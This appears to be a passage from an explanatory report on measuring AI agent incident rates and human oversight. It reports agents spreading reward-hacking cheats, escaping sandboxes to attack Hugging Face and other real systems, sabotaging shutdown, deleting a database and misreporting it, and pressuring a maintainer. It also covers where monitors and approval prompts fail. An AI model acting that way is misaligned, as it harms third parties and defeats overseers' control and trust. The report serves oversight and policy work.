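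According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the share of incidents with more serious consequences also rose. Wider use alone wouldn't raise that share, though giving agents riskier work could. The rise is therefore a more worrying sign for a regulator than the doubling in incidents.

Serious incidents are usually too rare for this formula. A developer that searches 141,006 runs and finds three has a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 runs, but with only three events the true rate could be quite different. The usual method is to calculate the range of rates compatible with finding three. At the low end, the developer would expect 0.62 incidents in that many runs and would find three or more only 2.5% of the time. At the high end, it would expect 8.77 and would find three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these expected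 counts by 141,006 gives an interval from about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 runs, so the highest plausible rate is about 14 times the lowest.

The same calculation works for any count of independent incidents.

| Incidents found | 95% interval for the number to expect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20 to 43 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

With intervals this wide, a small change in the incident count is weak evidence that the risk has changed. Suppose the developer searches another 141,006 runs after an update and finds six incidents instead of three. Even if the risk were the same both times, nine incidents would split six to three or more unevenly about half the time.

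The first row of the table is known as the *rule of three*. If n independent runs produce no incidents, the true rate is probably below 3/n. The reason is that a rate of p gives a clean record with probability (1 − p)^n, and this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. (The bound has an upper end only, so it isn't quite comparable with the other rows.)

A payment agent that makes 1,600 payments in a month without a mistake could therefore still have an error rate of up to 3/1,600, or about one in 530, which would mean about three wrong payments a month at the same volume. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 payments without an error, and the agent would need more than 15 years to make that many. A company with few agents can almost never prove from its own record that a serious event is rare enough to accept.

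### When one incident leads to another

All these intervals assume that incidents are independent, which may not be true of agents that work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

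When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's work, and an automatic check marked each submission in the record as accepted or rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. Once it contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw that cheat also cheated.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked well before the cheat was accepted but much less well afterwards.

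Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These percentages don't apply to agents in general. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. The task also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. But the experiments show that one agent's misconduct can make another's much more likely, even when the model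 and the rules stay the same.

Outbreaks make a count less informative than it looks. If every outbreak produces five incidents, 306 incidents amount to about 61 independent events, and the uncertainty grows by a factor of the square root of five on the formula's logarithmic scale. For the June and July figures, the interval for the ratio would widen to between 1.3 and 3.0. With outbreaks of 12, the interval would include 1, so the near-doubling could be due to chance.

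The Observatory's incidents probably don't cluster the way Vaid's did, because they mostly involve unconnected users whose agents never see each other's work. They could still cluster if, for example, a faulty update reached many users in the same week. A company whose agents share a codebase or a memory has more reason to worry about clustering.

Such a company can count linked incidents as one outbreak and calculate its interval from the number of outbreaks. To link incidents, it needs to record which agents could see each other's work. It can also check past months for clustering by dividing the variance of the monthly counts (the square of their standard deviation) by their average. This ratio is near 1 when incidents are independent. Abraham and colleagues found a ratio of 1.2 for self-driving incidents, which would widen an interval by only about 10%, whereas a ratio of 4 would double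 its width.

Clustering also weakens the rule of three. Suppose a company has 300 teams of agents, and each team completes 1,000 runs without an incident. If the runs were independent, the incident rate would probably be below one in 100,000 runs. But if one cheat would spread through a whole team, the company has only 300 independent observations, and up to 1% of teams could still have an outbreak.

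### Sorting trends when the data are poor

Most people who monitor agents will have neither a good count nor a good denominator. The framework from Mengesha and colleagues is for that situation. It begins with a precise question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" For the payment agent, the question could be "Among supplier payments that an agent makes without approval, how many go to the wrong account each quarter?"

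The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements, such as mandatory crash reports, are best. If these aren't available, the analyst combines partial sources or, if that isn't possible, asks experts for a plausible range. Under the framework, the analyst gives no estimate if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The two trends together determine the category.

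| Category | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring, in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect those still exposed and find out why harm is intensifying |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the existing measures |
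| Unclassifiable | Unclear or flat | Unclear or flat | Improve the data |

In the paper's clearest case, US operators of self-driving cars reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate that depends on Waymo's share of all autonomous driving, and the paper averages results based on shares of 49% and 68%. Using only one of these shares would give a rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, still below 9.4, so the paper's category for this case, Mitigating, is more certain than the exact rate.

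A case can count as "Mitigating" while total harm rises. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of two thirds. The case still counts as Mitigating because conversations in which users sought support about self-harm tripled over the same period, from 4 million to 12 million. A company whose agent use triples while its incidents double would get the same label.

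To show how firm a category is, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true value is very likely between half and double the estimate. A program then draws many possible values, sorts each draw into a category, and moves weight to Unclassifiable when the direction of either trend is in doubt. The self-driving case was 91% Mitigating. The chatbot case was 59% Mitigating, 32% Unclassifiable and 10% Escalating. The analyst chooses the uncertainty factors by judgement, so two careful people could get different percentages.

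The same calculation for the agent incidents of June and July uses the two counts with an allowance for chance, 1.7-fold growth in use based on OpenAI's user figures, and an uncertainty factor of 2 for each month's use. The result is about 84% Unclassifiable. Better counting of incidents would hardly change this, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the estimates of use.

The result also depends on which periods are chosen, because the framework compares only two and leaves out what happened between them. The Observatory's count was about the same in July as in the month to 12 March, at roughly ten incidents a day, but agent use almost certainly grew in between. Comparing those two months would probably show a fall in reported incidents per use, while comparing June with July might show a rise.

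## Measuring whether human supervision keeps up

An organisation can measure how closely people supervise its agents even when its incident rate is too uncertain to act on. A firm that sees one incident in two years may log thousands of approvals and interruptions in a week, so it can detect a change in supervision much sooner than a change in harm.

### Seven indicators

| Indicator | How to compute it | How it can mislead |
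|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Actions that a person directed or approved / all actions | The person may have clicked without reading |
| Automatic approval | Sessions in which the agent needs nobody's approval / all sessions | A new default setting can change it overnight |
| Interruptions | Turns in which the user stops the agent / all turns | People also interrupt agents for being slow |
| Unattended work | Time from when the agent starts a turn to when it stops | A faster model does more in the same time |
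| Monitoring coverage | Actions that a person or program checks / all actions | A check can miss the problem |
| Time to detection | Time of discovery minus time of the action | It leaves out whatever nobody has discovered |
| Review backlog | Previous backlog + new flags − completed reviews | Reviewers can shrink it by rushing |

A *turn* is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

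These indicators measure how much supervision agents get. To find the oversight gap, a company also has to decide which actions need supervision and compute the indicator for only those actions. Suppose its coding agents take 10,000 actions in a week and people approve 9,000 of them, so human involvement is 90% overall. If 200 of the actions changed live systems, where a mistake would do the most harm, and people approved only 120 of those, the oversight gap for those actions is 40%.

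### Anthropic's study of its own users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports real figures for several of these indicators, using data from two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude models into their software. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next, so it had to judge each call separately. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software work.

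Claude scored each API call by reading the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, then estimating how risky the action was and how independently the agent was working, both on a scale from 1 to 10. It also judged how complex the task was, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data themselves, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could.

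| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |
| API tool calls with human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones, 73% overall |
| API tool calls from agents with at least one safeguard | 80% |
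| API tool calls that are irreversible | 0.8% |
| Median length of a Claude Code turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |

The last two rows show why an average isn't enough to measure unattended work. The median turn barely changed in length while the longest turns nearly doubled, so a company tracking only the median would have missed the increase. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects that new users changed the mix of work, as the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February.

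The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When the researchers checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes identified a supervisor when there was none, for example when the agent was only moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats these figures as upper bounds. However, its customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see, so the 73% is best read as an upper bound only on the involvement visible at the time of the call.

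The whole study is also limited to one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API calls. Sampling individual calls gives more weight to agents that make many of them. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, which Claude couldn't distinguish from real use.

### Eight thousand actions in every million

At a rate of 0.8%, a developer whose agents make 10 billion tool calls a quarter would have 80 million irreversible actions. Most will do no harm, like Anthropic's example of sending an email to a customer, but some will be payments and deletions.

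As with incident rates, a falling share can hide a growing number of irreversible actions if agents' activity grows faster than the share falls.

The most useful figure for a regulator would be the number of irreversible actions taken with no human involvement, which combines two rows of the table. If people were involved in 73% of the 8,000 irreversible actions, the same share as for all calls, about 2,200 would have had no human involvement. The real number could be much lower, because people may reserve their approval for these actions, or higher, because complex tasks get less supervision. A developer that can label both whether an action is irreversible and whether a person was involved can publish this figure.

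### A new strategy or less attention?

Anthropic interprets its Claude Code results as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Sessions by Anthropic's own staff fit this interpretation. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene.

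The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The experienced users who still approve by hand could be doing most of the interrupting, in which case the two averages describe different people. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction however attentive the user is. People also interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

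Interruptions are also rare compared with actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June follow-up covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt led to around 10 actions on average. At that rate, 1,000 actions take about 100 turns, so the rise from 5% to 9% of turns adds only four interruptions. Many of those actions only read files and never needed approval, but four extra interruptions can't replace a check on every risky command.

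In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September and found some evidence that those who gave agents more autonomy did not make up for it with closer review or more safeguards. The researchers compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval habits for seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and the use of safeguards showed a significant link. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

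Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve at least one type of action without a close look (61% versus 67%). People who knew of a past incident or a worrying practice were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

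The survey has its own weaknesses. The developers described their own habits, and they don't represent developers in general because the researchers recruited them through social media, referrals and a paid research platform. Approving an agent's work without close review can also be sensible if the agent runs in a sealed test environment. 57% of the developers reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when necessary, as Anthropic's account predicts.

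The two readings may be compatible, because experienced users may well be supervising the quality of the agent's work while paying little attention to its dangers. In the survey, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. If users do supervise this way, more interruptions would be a good sign for the quality of the code but little evidence about the risk of a deleted database.

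Four kinds of data would help separate a change of strategy from neglect.

| Data | If users changed strategy | If users pay less attention |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions in automatically approved sessions, compared with the same user's manual sessions on similar tasks | Higher | The same or lower |
| Share of harmful actions that the user stopped in time | Steady or rising with experience | Falling with experience |
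| Share of planted errors that the user caught | Steady or rising with experience | Falling with experience |
| Incidents per 1,000 irreversible actions, on tasks of similar difficulty | Steady or falling with experience | Rising with experience |

Anthropic should be able to calculate the first row from the Claude Code records it already has. The second and fourth rows require a good count of incidents, and the third requires an experiment.

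### How much approval prompts catch

Anthropic has since run such an experiment, and the results suggest that approvals were already providing little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

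The testers weren't risking projects of their own, so engineers working on their employer's live systems might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automated reviewer, called auto mode, to replace the prompts. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding human review would have barely raised that rate, since people caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16. A second reviewer therefore adds less protection than its own catch rate suggests when both tend to miss the same things.

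Ordinary use shows a similar pattern. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier in the year. Most requests are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, so they evidently do push back when there is something meaningful to judge.

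Permission prompts often give people little information for judging a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions, concludes from earlier research that people may see a request without understanding it or weighing its consequences.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

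On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Figures for automatic approval from before and after that date therefore aren't comparable, because a jump would reflect the new setting more than any growth in users' trust. From then on, it makes more sense to keep separate counts of actions approved by a person, actions approved by an automated reviewer, and actions that neither checked. The last group isn't small, since 25% of interactive sessions before the change started with permission checks switched off.

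The June follow-up also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. If people moved their riskiest tasks into such sessions, every indicator based on interactive use could stay level while supervision fell.

### Reviewer capacity and alarm fatigue

Supervision also fails when there are too few people to do it. Suppose a company's agents take 12,000 actions an hour, an automatic check flags 1% of them for a person, and each review takes three minutes. The number of reviewers it needs is

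reviewers = flags per hour × minutes per review / 60

which gives 120 × 3 / 60 = 6. Four reviewers can handle 80 flags an hour, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After eight hours, 320 flagged actions are waiting, and the newest will wait another four hours even if the reviewers keep working. If the agents pause until someone approves, the cost is delay. If they carry on, a mistake has four hours in which to spread.

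Six is also a bare minimum. Flags come in bursts and people take breaks, so a team with no spare time falls behind in the first busy hour and can't catch up.

A stable backlog can be a bad sign too. If the four reviewers cut each review to two minutes, they get through all 120 flags and the backlog stops growing, but they may miss more problems. A company should track time per review as well as the backlog.

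*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to stop taking alarms seriously when there are many and nearly all are false. If two of the 120 actions flagged each hour are dangerous, reviewers see 59 harmless actions for every dangerous one, and approving becomes a habit.

Making the automatic check less sensitive reduces the reviewers' load but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic measured this trade-off in an early version of its automated reviewer. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In Anthropic's product, a blocked action normally goes back to the agent, which looks for another way. If the flags instead went to people at the company above,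 the first stage alone would produce about 1,020 false alarms an hour and occupy 51 reviewers. Using both stages would produce 48 false alarms an hour and occupy two or three reviewers.

Sending every agent action to a human reviewer can let more dangerous actions through than sending only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 actions and becomes less reliable after that. When 64% of actions went to review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when all actions were reviewed. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it and chose unusually difficult actions, so the percentages don't apply to any real team. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the idea that attention declines, though those testers were far from perfect even at the start.

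### Planting errors to test reviewers

A company can run its own version of the tester experiment by mixing fake items, such as an invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist, into the real queue at random times and counting how many the reviewers reject. The fakes must be impossible to carry out, so that approving one does no damage.

Suppose the company plants 40 false invoices in a quarter and its reviewers stop 30. Their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. If they also stopped 15 real errors, there were probably about 20 in total, so about five were paid by mistake. This estimate assumes the fakes are as hard to spot as real errors. Crude fakes make reviewers look better than they are, so it helps to base the fakes on past incidents.

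The company also has to count how often reviewers reject good payments, because a reviewer who rejects every payment will catch every fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding the system doesn't harm anyone's career where managers measure throughput. A reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing 20 flags an hour has a good reason to check each one less carefully.

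### What override rates can show

An *override* is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what an agent proposed. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) proposes automatically recording eight standard fields for every exchange between an expert and an AI system, including the recommendation, the reasons for it, the risk level and any override. Institutions could then compare override rates across tasks and models. The paper leaves to later research the question of whether these records would predict harm.

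An override rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often the agent was wrong. Suppose the medical-records agent writes 1,000 summaries at each of two hospitals. At each hospital, 50 summaries contain a serious error and doctors override 50.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong summaries that doctors overrode | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct summaries that doctors overrode | 5 of 950 | 45 of 950 |

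The first hospital's doctors catch 90% of the errors and the second's catch 10%. To find this out, each hospital would need a senior doctor to check a random sample of summaries against the files, including ones that nobody overrode.

Evidence from medicine suggests that people do go along with wrong advice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians used AI to diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when using the AI.

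Changes in an override rate can be more informative than its level. If the rate falls from 5% to 1% in a month when the agent hasn't changed, the doctors are probably checking its work less carefully. If it falls after a new model arrives, the hospital needs to plant errors again to tell whether the agent improved or the doctors became less careful.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A high rate of involvement or override doesn't count as success by itself. According to the paper, a supervisor must also understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to override or stop high-risk systems. A company can test this in a drill by telling a supervisor without warning to stop an agent,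 then measuring the time from that instruction until the agent's last action ends.

Gaube and colleagues separate oversight into three layers, which need different indicators. Real-time oversight means correcting individual outputs, so backlog and interruptions are relevant. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns over weeks and changing the system, which requires tracking trends in overrides and incidents. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts, which depends on whether the records are complete.

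### Monitoring coverage and time to detection

People can't watch everything, so developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system. Probes read signals from inside the model, a second model reviews its behaviour, an AI agent investigates suspicious cases, and people respond after further automated investigation. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that outside testers had found gaps in the system as it stood in July.

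OpenAI's commitment means full coverage of a category that OpenAI defines. To work out the share of all its agent activity that it monitors, an outsider would also need to know how much takes place outside that category. Even complete coverage doesn't guarantee detection. The share of dangerous actions that supervision stops is roughly

share stopped = coverage × catch rate × share of alerts handled in time

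With 90% coverage, an 80% catch rate and 75% of alerts handled in time, supervision stops 54% of harmful actions. A company that reported only its coverage would make its supervision look much more effective than it is.

Time to detection determines whether an alert can still prevent harm. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's monitor in March reviewed coding sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. In a 45-minute session, an action in the first minute could therefore go unexamined for up to 75 minutes. That delay is short compared with the two months it took to detect and report a false tip that a Claude model sent to the police, but too long to stop a payment. The monitor had also flagged every case that OpenAI's staff reported through formal channels, which is encouraging but only tests the monitor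 on behaviour that people noticed.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or calls in a person. The need for such monitoring depends on the stakes, whether anyone can reverse the action, and how much freedom the agent has to choose tools and remember past sessions. Since any single check will miss some failures, the report recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. For example, a check on each payment an agent makes would stop a transfer to a known fraudster, but only a check across steps would detect 50 small payments to the same new account.

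Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly adjusted monitor either overwhelms people or misses critical failures. Monitoring can cost much less when most actions need only a quick look. Anthropic's early automated reviewer, for example, let harmless actions such as file searches through without a check, and used its slower stage only on actions that its fast stage had flagged.

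### What outsiders can learn from company documents

A company can have good tools but nobody in charge of them. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey in which 38% of 2,050 IT and engineering staff said their organisation had no clear owner for monitoring AI. Cisco published the survey and sells monitoring products, so the figure needs some caution. Who is responsible for monitoring AI is still a good question for regulators and customers to ask, because the answer should be a person's name and requires no data.

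Customers and the public can also look at what a company discloses. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which researchers first designed to assess how well countries could withstand AI risks. The new version scores companies that supply agents, and the paper tries it on Microsoft's public documents. It looks for three things:

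- Vulnerability: how far the company's products spread, and how much customers and critical infrastructure come to depend on them.
- Coping capacity: whether customers get tools to detect a failure promptly, and help in responding to it.
- Adaptive capacity: whether the company reduces future failures, for example by limiting use in critical areas, advising customers to keep a person involved, testing its products aggressively and reporting what went wrong.

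The approach suits people who will never see an agent's logs, and it considers harm to third parties, which a company's own risk assessment may leave out. Its weakness is that it relies on documents, which describe the safeguards a company offers rather than how many customers use them. A supplier with an excellent monitoring dashboard would look good even if hardly any customers had switched it on. If suppliers disclosed the share of customers who use each safeguard, that share would serve as an indicator, and suppliers of online services can usually calculate it.

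## Judging a single serious event

Measuring a rate takes many observations, but some events are serious enough to act on after a single case. If the payment agent empties the company's account overnight, its average loss per payment over several years might still look tolerable. Even so, the company would stop the agent rather than wait for a second case.

### Why one event can be enough

A single event can justify action if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a repeat would cost $5 million, and pausing the agent for a week costs $20,000. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a repeat that week is above 0.4%. Nobody can rule out a chance that high, because a rate based on one event has a very wide uncertainty interval.

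An event can also show that a kind of failure happens at all. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its agents break out of their test environment once in 1,000 runs or once in a million, but considers the lower rate 99 times as likely. If an agent then breaks out during the first 10,000 runs, the developer should consider the two rates about equally likely, because at least one breakout was almost certain at the higher rate and had only about a 1% chance at the lower one.

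How much people learn from an event depends on what they already expected. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July. The attack was therefore weak evidence of a new ability, but much stronger evidence that agents would attack an outside company without being told to and that their developer might not notice for days.

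### Indicators, indications and warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has a method for judging such events, adapted from military intelligence. During the Cold War, analysts listed the signs that would precede an attack, such as troop movements, and watched for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the same idea to AI. It uses *indicator* for a kind of behaviour worth watching for, rather than a quantity such as an incident rate, and *indication* for documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. For example, resisting shutdown is an indicator, and an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials is an indication.

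The method has seven indicators:

- Scheming: covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to cooperate.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- Deception: creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, data or help beyond the agent's limits.
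- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations.
- Drift: gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

The indications then determine a warning level. The report's summary refers to five levels, but its scale has six, numbered from 0 to 5.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
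| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings of the same indicator; any such behaviour in deployment is still sporadic |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; or behaviour that was once rare becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
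| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that operate outside their limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections that don't work and harm at scale; or an AI system pursuing the wrong goals by itself, with effects that cascade through connected systems |

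Evidence moves up from Level 1 when the behaviour appears outside the laboratory. It moves up further if the behaviour recurs elsewhere, combines several indicators, does measurable harm or defeats the controls meant to stop it.

The criteria are unclear about whether a case needs all four features in the first part of Level 4 or only one. In the first case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, from 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. They find three indicators in this case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case reached Level 4 by itself if one feature is enough, but not if all four are required, because the incident was isolated.

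The scale also doesn't specify a response for any level, so a company or regulator has to add one before using a level as a threshold.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents running on its models could exploit security flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

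Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check their method. They hoped to find details of that program at Hugging Face. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the program made no such check.

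OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four patterns: cheating to earn a better score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It also found that complex cheating became more common during training, and that the training then reinforced it.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also misused an account at another company and an application that a customer ran on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* described the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind the company had found.

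OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected service, but the leaders of the response didn't know how significant the message board was. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back online the next day.

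The alert of 27 June shows why a company should track how it handles alerts as well as how many problems its monitor catches.

### Other serious incidents in 2026

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs and three models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) recounts that the instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. In one incident, code that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems belonging to people unconnected to the test.

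Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its outside evaluation partners. That explains much of what happened, since the instructions were false. But Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that the action would be an actual attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

In the UK AI Security Institute's test in July, agents attacked real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This test was different because the institute had allowed internet access. Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that these agents didn't need to escape, because they could already do more than the testers intended. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who spotted the attempt and refused. Sources differ even on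 the number of unauthorised actions in this test. Bhushan gives 19, while IST gives 17, 15 of them by Mythos 5.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

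OpenAI's agents also took over DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised to publish its own framework.

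| Incident | How it came to light | Known harm | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intruder | Private data and code taken, servers compromised | Hugging Face: 5 days from the break-in; OpenAI: 10 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Anthropic searched old runs | Access to three organisations' systems | About three months for the earliest |
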